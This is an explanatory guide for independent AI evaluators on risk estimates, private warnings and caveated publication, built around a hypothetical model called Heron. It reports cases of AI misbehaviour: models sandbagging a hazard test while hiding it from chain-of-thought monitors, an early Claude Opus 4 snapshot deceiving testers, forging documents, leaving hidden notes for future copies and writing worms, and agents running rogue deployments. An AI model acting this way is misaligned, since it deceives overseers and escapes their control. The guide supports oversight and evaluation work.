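Real routes overlap, though. A trick that gets past Heron's safeguards for one target will probably work for the others. If all ten routes depend on the same ability and the same safeguards, the total falls only slightly, to 8.2%. If they also depend on the same group of attackers deciding to act, it falls to 5.9%. If they are one route described in ten ways, the total is 0.9%, the same as for a single route. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends calculating any shared link once rather than treating the routes as separate.

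Multiplying probabilities can also understate the risk of a single route. Suppose 10% of all break-ins at water companies do serious harm, but the figure is 40% when the attackers are skilled enough to get past an AI model's safeguards. The last link should then be 0.4, which makes the total 3.6% instead of 0.9%. The same problem arises when the model acts on its own, because a model that tried to do harm would probably also try to hide it. OpenAI told its models to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge and conceal that they were doing so. A monitor reading their chain of thought caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. A monitor's success rate on models that aren't hiding anything would therefore greatly overstate its chance of catching one that is.

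A chain that covers one attack also understates the risk from many attacks. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts separately because AI can increase both.

Adding more links doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. If eight links each have a 95% chance of holding, the whole chain has a 66% chance, but a cautious analyst who puts each link at 80% will get 17%. Murray and colleagues warn that splitting a step into specific paths inevitably leaves out some that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall guess. For simplicity, their own model omits the usual allowance for paths nobody has thought of.

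Cautious people can just as easily overstate the risk. If the nonprofit raised each of its last three guesses by half, no single guess would look unreasonable, but the total would go from 0.9% to 3%, more than three times too high. It is better to make honest guesses and then allow for caution when choosing how to respond.

### Reporting a range

Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. Completing one model this way can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. An evaluator with only days can't do that, but it could copy a check the team ran on its reviewers. The researchers gave a security expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. Testing one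 reviewer doesn't prove much, but it takes little effort.

Suppose the nonprofit keeps 0.9 for ability, but thinks the safeguards link could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the use link from 0.07 to 0.6, and the harm link from 0.02 to 0.5. Multiplying all the low values gives 0.04%, and multiplying all the high ones gives 22%. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a 90% range for the product is roughly 0.1% to 7%.

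The average across that range is nearly 2%, about twice the best guess, because the true figures could be further above the guesses than below them. For example, the true figure for the harm link could be 40 points above the nonprofit's guess but only 8 points below it. The nonprofit should compare the average with its threshold, because the formula is based on expected harm.

The nonprofit could then write: "We put the chance of serious harm in the first year at about 2%. It could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 7%, mainly because we don't know how much damage an intruder could do." Its next step should then be to talk to a water engineer, who would know whether staff could run the plant by hand. An hour's conversation might narrow the range more than another hundred runs of Heron.

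A wide range can still be informative. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help was 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave a median of 0.6%, with a range of 0.1% to 3.3%. They disagreed somewhat with Righetti about the level of risk, but in both sets of central estimates, AI multiplied the risk by six or seven.

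### Three yardsticks for "too dangerous"

The nonprofit still needs a standard for deciding whether 2% is too much. It could use the developer's safety framework, the risk from models already available, or its own view of how much risk is tolerable.

Showing that a developer has broken a commitment is much easier than showing that a model is unsafe. Suppose Heron's developer has promised not to release any model that can break into critical infrastructure until outsiders have tested its safeguards. The nonprofit then has to show only that Heron has this ability and that no outsider has tested its safeguards. If it is 90% sure of the first and 99% sure of the second, it can be 89% sure that the release would break the promise, without guessing what attackers might do. The developer also can't dismiss the standard as an outsider's opinion. But the nonprofit would not have shown that the release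 is dangerous, because some breaches are harmless.

This works only if the commitment is precise. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Outsiders can test for that, though they may disagree about what counts as well defended. The release rule is vaguer, requiring that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards met this standard, based on an internal report that it has published only in summary. An outsider who disagreed would have to argue about what "sufficiently" means, and would again have to estimate the risk.

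Other frameworks have had similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that Anthropic had not explained how it set the danger thresholds in its policy at the time. Anthropic kept a list of the specific weapons-related abilities it was worried about, but shared the list only with selected organisations. An evaluator who hasn't seen such a list can't tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Some developers have no framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published one.

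A framework may also allow a company to relax its safeguards when a rival does. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, found that six large developers consider how risky their models are compared with competitors'. Some of them may lower their safeguards if a rival releases an equally able model with weaker ones.

Comparing a model with those already available is sensible in principle, but it can miss small increases that compound. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 20% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by about six. Two companies can also each cite the other's model to argue that their own adds little risk. An evaluator can guard against these problems by fixing the baseline at a particular date, or by asking what the risk would be if every developer behaved like this one. Anthropic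 answered that question in its February 2026 risk report.

The evaluator's own view of tolerable risk is the most flexible standard, but also the easiest for a developer to reject. A limit borrowed from another field is less arbitrary. For example, US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Righetti used a limit the developer had already accepted, comparing an independent estimate of the harm from bioterrorism with the $100 billion that OpenAI's framework uses to define severe harm.

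An evaluator should generally start with the framework wherever it is specific, because that leaves the least to argue about. If the framework is vague or too weak, the evaluator has to set its own limit and should publish it before seeing the results. Otherwise, it will struggle to convince anyone that it didn't choose the limit to fit its conclusion.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

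In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to check its reasoning. The report covers nine uncertain routes to catastrophe, including poisoning the training data of later models and escaping to run elsewhere. For each, Anthropic considered how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult the actions would be, and what obstacles the model would face. It gave no overall probability because it didn't think it understood the routes well enough to agree on one.

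Much of the argument rested on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted all three of Anthropic's conclusions: that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, that it was also low for the other models covered, and that Opus 4.1 was one of those models. It also agreed that each of the nine routes contributed little risk. It fully accepted the claim about unreliability but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals.

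METR had three significant objections. The main one was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing them down. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found the pressure might not have been negligible. METR also thought that Opus 4 might recognise tests without mentioning it. Finally, Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR thought current models might conceivably manage either if a company took no precautions.

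None of this changed METR's conclusion, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. An evaluator can reject part of a safety argument and still accept its conclusion if the other parts are enough to show that the risk is low. But the conclusion then depends more heavily on those parts, so the same objections would matter far more if a later model were much more capable.

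That began to happen with Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but was "uncertain" whether the model was incapable of hiding bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR would have been less confident overall if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, and nobody has that evidence before a release.

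METR was more critical of Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed without other evidence. METR said Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability they could choose for the model being able to replace a junior researcher within three months was "<50% chance". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

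### Harm that nobody can undo

Anthropic said it worried less about targeted sabotage of its safety research partly because it could reverse most of the harm if it caught the problem quickly. Reversibility matters just as much when an evaluator judges a release. Publishing a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own computers, is the clearest case of a release that nobody can undo.

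Suppose Heron's developer planned to publish its weights. Users could retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the access and safeguards link would rise from 0.5 to nearly 1, and the yearly risk from 0.9% to 1.8%. The developer also couldn't withdraw the model after the first attack. Over five years, the chance of serious harm would be about 8.7%. That is probably too high, because newer models would overtake Heron and water companies would improve their defences. If Heron added nothing to the risk after two years, the five-year chance would be about 3.6%.

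Objecting before a release is also more valuable when the release is irreversible. If the developer kept Heron on its own servers and could prevent 80% of the harm by withdrawing it after the first incident, an early objection would avert only the other 20%. In the worked case, the threshold for open dissent would then be 83%, compared with 49% if withdrawal were impossible. An evaluator can therefore reasonably oppose publishing the weights on weaker evidence than it would need to oppose a hosted release.

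A developer might reply that this reasoning could block any release. Nobody can prove that a set of weights will never contribute to a disaster, and a critic can always imagine one that does permanent harm. Delaying a release can also do permanent harm. Righetti notes that some experts regard the whole discussion of AI-assisted bioterrorism as speculative.

The developer would be right if the evaluator had only an imagined disaster. Irreversibility makes a harm worse, but it isn't evidence that the model has the ability to cause it. Before accepting weaker evidence because a harm is irreversible, the evaluator should have a confirmed finding and a defensible guess for every other step in the threat model. It should also ask whether the same argument would have blocked earlier releases that turned out to be harmless. Ten harmless releases would be good evidence against an argument that predicted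 disaster most of the time. They would be weak evidence against a 2% risk, because even if one release in four did serious harm, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten.

The nonprofit can also ask for a step the developer can reverse. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities before extending access to more defenders. Heron's developer could similarly offer the model only through its own servers for three months, let outsiders attack the safeguards, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

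## Warning the developer in private

The nonprofit can privately ask Heron's developer for a slower release, or just a second look at the three break-ins. A mistaken private warning does so little harm that, in the worked case, a 0.3% chance of danger was enough to justify sending one.

### Why a weak sign is enough

The developer can often settle the question faster than the evaluator. The nonprofit has an early checkpoint and a few days left, while the developer has the version it means to release, the safeguards that will surround it, the training records, and enough computing power to repeat a 20-run test ten times overnight. The developer could test whether Heron's final version still gets into the water company and have the answer before the nonprofit finished its second batch.

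Sending many weak warnings can make the developer take later ones less seriously. If the nonprofit sends ten warnings, each with a 1% chance of being right, there is a 90% chance that all ten are wrong, and the developer's staff will probably skim the eleventh. The nonprofit can reduce this problem by labeling each warning by urgency, so that staff can easily tell "please look at this when you can" from "please don't release the model until you have checked this".

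A warning also gives the developer time to prepare a rebuttal, but evaluators often have to show developers their text before publication anyway. Company lawyers may be a bigger obstacle. Charnock and colleagues note that incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them with evaluators. A written warning could presumably end up in court too, so the developer may prefer to talk by phone. The nonprofit can agree to a call, but it should send the warning in writing afterwards.

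### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage, in case its own tests missed something. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reprints Apollo's summary. Apollo put the model in invented situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. In one, the model discovered that a company was about to replace it with a successor that had a different goal.

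The snapshot deceived more than any leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked about it. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and didn't believe the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

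Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour itself, and attributed most of it to a known fault it had not yet fixed. The snapshot was too ready to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. For example, when a system prompt told early snapshots to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they searched for weapons-grade nuclear material.

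Apollo's scenarios were likely to bring this fault out. Most of the system prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none simply asked for a helpful and honest assistant. Some details were obviously artificial, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic was therefore unsure of the absolute level of risk, but it called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

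While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left a dataset out of fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. It was the only dataset with harmful system prompts. An outsider who could only send the model requests would never have discovered the omission. Anthropic restored the dataset, but it didn't think the omission was the sole cause and also had to change its training in several other ways. In one test, Anthropic used the system prompt to ask the model to help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots of the model complied almost every time, while the final model did so about as rarely as previous Claude models.

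Anthropic released the model without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Based on its own tests with similar scenarios, it believed that the model now behaved roughly like other models on the market.

Apollo Research compared the two versions in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), published four weeks after the release. When the system prompt included a goal without emphasizing it, or included no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the snapshot, though still more often than any Claude Sonnet model. When the prompt stated that nothing else mattered, the overall rate did not change significantly, falling on four tasks and rising on three.

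This pattern is weak evidence against Anthropic's explanation. If obedience to system prompts caused most of the scheming, reducing that obedience should have reduced scheming most under the most forceful prompts. But the goals Apollo gave the model could be harmless, such as promoting renewable energy, and a model that has learned to resist harmful prompts might still pursue a harmless goal too far.

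Apollo gives three reasons for its advice. The snapshot schemed far more than earlier models under insistent prompts, it schemed at least occasionally on almost every test without them, and some of its actions seemed more determined and more harmful than anything Apollo had seen. But Apollo didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model or which safeguards it planned to use, and found it hard to predict ordinary behaviour from such artificial scenarios. Apollo is still unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious.

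This evidence would have been weak support for publicly opposing the model's release, especially since Apollo thought the model couldn't cause a catastrophe. It was more than enough to justify privately asking the developer to investigate, and the snapshot did have a serious fault.

Critics mostly objected to the follow-up. They argued that in ordinary IT auditing, a company fixes the fault, finds out why it happened and has the auditors check that part again, because a fix can fail or cause new problems. They also worried that one obvious fault had taken up Apollo's time and hidden subtler ones. Others thought Anthropic could safely release a model with such limited abilities without a second audit, and praised the company for publishing the problems at all.

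The critics were right about retesting. Apollo had already built the tests, and running them on the final version before release would have shown that the changes worked in one setting but not in the other. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes making this routine. The company would document what it changed and why, and the outside verifier would run a proportionate retest that also looked for new faults.

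Apollo has since tested some models closer to release. In early 2026 it examined near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, according to Apollo Research.

### What to put in the warning

Apollo's advice became public when Anthropic published it, and Fortune (2025) reported that a safety group had explicitly advised against deploying an early version of the model. Apollo says people sometimes misunderstood the advice, which was that Anthropic shouldn't deploy that early version until it had investigated further and done more safety training.

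Apollo later published the wording it would have preferred. In the new version, Apollo specifies that the high rates of scheming occurred in its evaluations and says that everyday users would probably experience some deception. It also asks Anthropic to find the cause and do more safety training before deploying the model.

An evaluator should write every private warning so that a stranger could understand it, since the developer may publish it. The nonprofit's warning about Heron could look like this.

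| Part | What the nonprofit could write |
|---|---|
| Finding | Heron got from a guest account into the control software of our simulated water company in 3 of 20 runs. We attach the logs. |
| Confidence | We have read all three transcripts and think the break-ins are real, but we have not repeated the test. The true success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. |
| Conditions | We used the early checkpoint with its safeguards off. We attach our tools and prompts. |
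| Possible harm | An attacker could leave a city without safe water for days. We put the chance of serious harm in the first year at about 2%, with a range of 0.1% to 7%. |
| Requested action | Please run the test 200 times on the release version, with the safeguards on and then off. If Heron still gets in with them on, please limit the release to vetted customers until you have fixed this. |
| Reply date | Please confirm receipt within a day and send us your results within three days. If we hear nothing, we will write to your board. |

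The nonprofit should state separately how sure it is that the break-ins happened and how likely it thinks serious harm is. Apollo had strong evidence that the snapshot schemed in its tests but little evidence about what it would do for ordinary users, and Apollo didn't make this difference clear in its original advice.

The evaluator should also request an action the developer can finish in time. The developer can run the test 200 times in three days, but nobody can prove in that time that Heron is safe.

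### Sending a result before repeating it

Once the nonprofit has read the three transcripts and checked the simulation for obvious faults, it should usually warn the developer and repeat the test at the same time.

Waiting for the repeat may spare the developer a false alarm, but it uses up days in which the developer could act. Suppose the second batch takes three days, and a warning has a 30% chance of changing the release with six days left but only 15% with three. If the chance of danger is 2%, waiting gives up

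0.02 × (0.30 − 0.15) × 1,000 = 3 units

of expected benefit, and saves at most 1 unit of the developer's time. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance of danger is below about 0.7%. If the release were three months away, a three-day delay would barely reduce the warning's influence, and the nonprofit should finish the repeat first.

The nonprofit has to make clear that it hasn't repeated the result. If the second batch reveals a fault in the test, the nonprofit should tell the developer as quickly as it sent the warning, or the developer will have less reason to trust its next warning.

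The nonprofit should keep a dated copy of the warning, the names of the people who received it, the logs, and its own estimate of the danger at the time. Without these, nobody could establish later whether the nonprofit had missed a danger or the developer had ignored a warning. If the nonprofit wants to prove the date without revealing the contents, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. Anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation to check that it hasn't been altered, because changing a single letter would produce a different code.

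The record should also show whether the nonprofit has tested a fix or only heard about it from the developer. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with a weakness in GPT-5.5's protection against misuse for hacking. OpenAI may well have solved the problem, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration.

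### How often developers respond in public

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined whether AI companies act on outsiders' findings. It covered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. In 211 of these, a test had revealed a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

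The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. They found evidence that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 hazards, and only one case involved binding action.

Companies may not have ignored all 154 findings. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. The 154 would therefore include any problem that a company fixed quietly, fixed publicly without mentioning who found it, or investigated and had good reason to conclude needed no fix.

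Companies can have good reasons for saying little. Describing a new filter in detail may help people get around it, and a company's own staff may have found the same fault first. Even with Opus 4, where Anthropic published Apollo's findings and described what it had changed, it is unclear how far the changes were a response to Apollo, because Anthropic had also seen the problem in its own tests.

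The true response rate could therefore be much higher than 14%. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they responded to 57% of the significant risks. The public record would look the same if they had fixed none of the 154.

The study also provides little evidence about how often private warnings work, because it started from published reports. If a developer fixes a problem before anyone publishes it, the study may never count it. But a private warning would be worth sending even at the lowest rate. If it had a 14% chance of changing Heron's release instead of 30%, the threshold for sending it would rise only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

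The figures do show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has acted. An evaluator can use the warning to ask for permission to report publicly whether the developer fixed the problem. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators working inside AI companies to publish reports at least quarterly that list any recommendations the developer hasn't addressed. They also want developers to publish plans for the recommendations they accept.

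### When a warning goes unanswered

Software security researchers have about thirty years of experience with companies that don't respond to warnings. Their usual practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is to report a flaw to the company that makes the software and publish it only after the company has had enough time to fix it (*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, 2024).

Many security researchers decide in advance how long a company has to fix a flaw before they publish it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helped establish the practice, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A standard deadline is harder to mistake for a threat, because every company gets the same one. It also stops a company from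 postponing publication indefinitely by promising a fix.

Several proposals would extend this practice to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard report templates, legal protection for testers who act in good faith, and centres that pass reports to everyone who needs them. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports about hacking. Such a centre would help if the method for getting past Heron's safeguards also worked on rival models, since the nonprofit would otherwise have to warn each company itself. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents its own reporting system, notes that coordination is particularly hard when a flaw affects several AI systems.

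AI models are much harder to fix than ordinary software, where a company can often correct a flaw by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update. There is no equally simple way to remove a model's ability to hack. The developer can retrain the model, add filters or restrict access, but retraining may only partly work, as happened with Opus 4, and none of these steps changes copies that people have already downloaded. A description of how to misuse the model could therefore help attackers for as long as anyone can run it, so the evaluator should withhold the method even after a deadline has passed.

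The usual deadlines are also too long. Heron comes out in six days, so a 90-day deadline would expire twelve weeks after the release. In software security, people are usually already using the flawed product, and the deadline limits how long they remain exposed without knowing it. The public isn't exposed to Heron yet, and the nonprofit's best chance of preventing harm ends on release day. The nonprofit should set its deadline by counting back from that day, which is why its warning asks for results three days before the release.

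The nonprofit can use those three days to contact people more senior than those it first approached. Charnock and colleagues suggest a senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They suggest involving a government body if the company has failed to address particularly serious concerns. With so little time, the nonprofit may have to contact the senior safety employee and the board on the same day.

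If the developer replies with logs showing that Heron never got in during 200 runs on the release version, the nonprofit should lower its estimate of the danger. But if the developer writes only that it takes safety seriously, the nonprofit has learned almost nothing and should treat the warning as unanswered.

A developer's silence can be evidence. Suppose a developer that had found the break-ins harmless would tell the nonprofit its finding by the deadline 90% of the time, while one that had confirmed the danger would do so only 60% of the time. Silence is then four times as likely if the danger is real (40% versus 10%), so it raises the nonprofit's estimate of the probability of danger from 2% to about 7.5%.

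That is just below the 8% threshold for a published caveat in the worked case. But the threshold for a caveat, like the one for open dissent, falls when quieter objections have failed. If publication would now add 20 percentage points of influence instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 4%, and the nonprofit should publish. If the developer never answers anyone, the nonprofit learns nothing from its silence, but the lower threshold still applies.

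The nonprofit can publish only if its contract allows it to. An evaluator usually sees an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, whereas a security researcher who finds a flaw in a program already on sale is often free to write about it. Before accepting the checkpoint, the nonprofit should therefore negotiate the deadline for the developer's reply and the right to publish a warning if the developer doesn't answer it.

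## Publishing findings with a caveat

Suppose the developer's reply has not settled the nonprofit's concern about Heron, and the contract allows the nonprofit to publish. The nonprofit doesn't have enough evidence to call for halting the release, but it can tell the public what it saw and what it could not find out. Most readers will know only what the nonprofit writes about the test, so a careless sentence can mislead them even if it is true.

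### Five caveats and how to word them

A caveat can concern limited access, an unreliable measurement, withheld evidence, a disputed interpretation, or a danger that the tests could not rule out. The table gives an invented example of how to word each caveat.

| Caveat | Wording that fits the evidence | Vague wording that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | We had an early checkpoint for eight working days, with its safeguards off. We have not tested the version that the company will release. | Our access was limited. |
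| Unreliable measurement | Heron solved all 30 of our practice exercises, so they cannot show how hard an exercise it could solve. | Heron did well, although every benchmark has limitations. |
| Withheld evidence | The developer asked us to leave out what it told us about Heron's training. Without that information, we would have put the chance of serious harm at 1% rather than 2%. | We have left out some confidential details. |
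| Disputed interpretation | The developer agrees that Heron broke into our simulation three times, but thinks a real company's staff would have stopped it. We think they probably would not. | The developer disputes our findings. |
| Danger not ruled out | Heron never tried to copy itself to another computer in 100 runs. A true rate of up to 3% would still fit that result. | We cannot rule out that Heron would copy itself. |

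An evaluator needs hardly any evidence of danger to publish most of these sentences. For example, any report the nonprofit writes should say that it had eight days with an early checkpoint, which is true whether or not Heron is safe. The 8% threshold from the worked case applies to publishing the three break-ins, because those are the findings that might cause a false alarm.

If an evaluator writes only that its access was limited, readers can't tell whether it lacked a minor tool or never used the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, were more specific in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They stated that their review was relatively lightweight, that it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and that they did not have the closer access Anthropic had announced for other METR staff a few days earlier. Readers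 can therefore tell that the reviewers checked Anthropic's reasoning and did no testing of their own for the review.

The usual advice is to publish a range for measurements. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends a range for almost every evaluation.

A published range can mislead readers if it leaves out the main source of error. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined an index that combines Anthropic's results on many benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, by METR's main estimate, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about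 how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the confidence interval would have thought a large acceleration was nearly certain, when there might have been almost none on this measure.

A sentence can also be more precise than the evidence supports. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public August 2026 report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".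 METR was right, because nobody can yet measure this kind of speed-up to within 2%.

When evaluators and developers disagree, readers need to know exactly what they disagree about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If METR had written only that it disagreed with Anthropic's report, many readers would have assumed it thought the models were dangerous.

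The phrase "we cannot rule out" is true of nearly every model and nearly every danger, so readers learn nothing from it unless the evaluator adds a number or describes how far the danger could go. METR described the extent of a danger in May 2026. It concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits broad analysis and deep access for a conclusion "without the caveats needed by previous projects".

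### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

That conclusion comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information, such as how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

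The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but no company had the right to approve the public report as a whole. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which had required it to submit certain reports for approval. However, each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and could silently leave the project at any point before it approved the release of that information.

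If companies can withdraw from an evaluation silently, the published report can mislead readers even if everything in it is accurate. Suppose five companies take part and one drops out because the evaluator's private findings about it are bad. The evaluator then publishes a fair account of the other four, the industry looks safer than it is, and readers never learn that there was a fifth. An evaluator can prevent this by naming the participants at the start.

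To tell readers how much they were missing, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, which it acknowledges was a subjective decision, and the companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims. A reader could easily take the statement to mean that the companies had removed very little. Adding a count would have made it clearer, for example: "The companies removed 23 passages, and we think none of them would change our conclusions."

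### Leaving out unflattering claims

METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

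This is a sound standard for any single claim. A poorly supported claim about a side issue distracts readers and gives the company something easy to rebut. By its own account, METR omitted only claims that were both poorly supported and marginal. If it had also omitted poorly supported claims about important dangers, it would have been biased towards silence. An evaluator that publishes only what it can solidly defend requires near certainty, but in the worked case an 8% chance of danger was enough to justify a caveat.

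The standard becomes a bias if the evaluator applies it only to unflattering claims. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is careless about safety. It notices five small, independent signs of carelessness, each 1.5 times as likely at a careless company as at a careful one. It couldn't solidly defend a conclusion based on any one of them, but together they multiply the odds of carelessness by 1.5^5, or about 7.6, and raise the probability to 46%. If it leaves out all five, its readers stay at 10%. That would be the right estimate only if the evaluator had also left out five equally weak signs that the company was careful.

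The omitted claims that METR mentions were all unflattering, and it attributes the decision to omit them partly to its relationships with the companies, so there was probably some bias. The bias was probably small, since the claims were marginal and METR stands by its conclusions. Avoiding comparisons may have been the more serious omission, because a government deciding which company to inspect first would want to know which one had the weakest monitoring. But fewer companies might have taken part if they had expected a ranking. One reader commented on METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

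An evaluator can guard against this bias by applying the same standard to favourable claims and listing everything it leaves out and why. It could then ask someone from another organisation, bound by the same confidentiality agreement, to check whether the omissions mostly favour the company.

### How confidentiality removes the evidence

Routine confidentiality rules can prevent an evaluator from writing an honest caveat. In February 2026, METR described a confidentiality policy with six levels of sensitivity. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, what it can do and when the tests will take place, and they refer to the model by a codename. When METR's staff comment on AI companies, they must use only public information and say so. METR also warns them against confirming that it lacks access to something,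 because listeners could work out by elimination what it does have.

These rules make sense for conversations, where a stray remark could reveal a company's plans, but they also restrict the details that a caveat about limited access needs. If the nonprofit writes that it tested an early checkpoint for eight days and never saw the final version, it reveals when it had access and what it lacked. Unless the developer permits it to publish those facts, it may have to write only that its access was limited.

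A developer can also remove evidence when it reviews the text. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes and kept all their conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Linford reports in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (2026) that Anthropic also gave up its veto over what they publish. It kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

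An evaluator may be free to publish its conclusions but not the evidence for them. For the November assessment, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A caveat about withheld evidence could hardly be better, but readers still can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence well.

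### Terms to settle before testing

The nonprofit has the most bargaining power before it accepts the checkpoint, while the developer still wants the test. The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter is a good starting point for the contract. Its signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements. A company could request redactions only within a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators could speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter.

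The signatories give the AEF-1 standard as an example of such terms and cite the Frontier Risk Report, along with work by Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio, as early cases of its adoption. But the companies in METR's pilot could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the letter would allow. An evaluator should therefore check what its own contract allows rather than rely on a standard's name.

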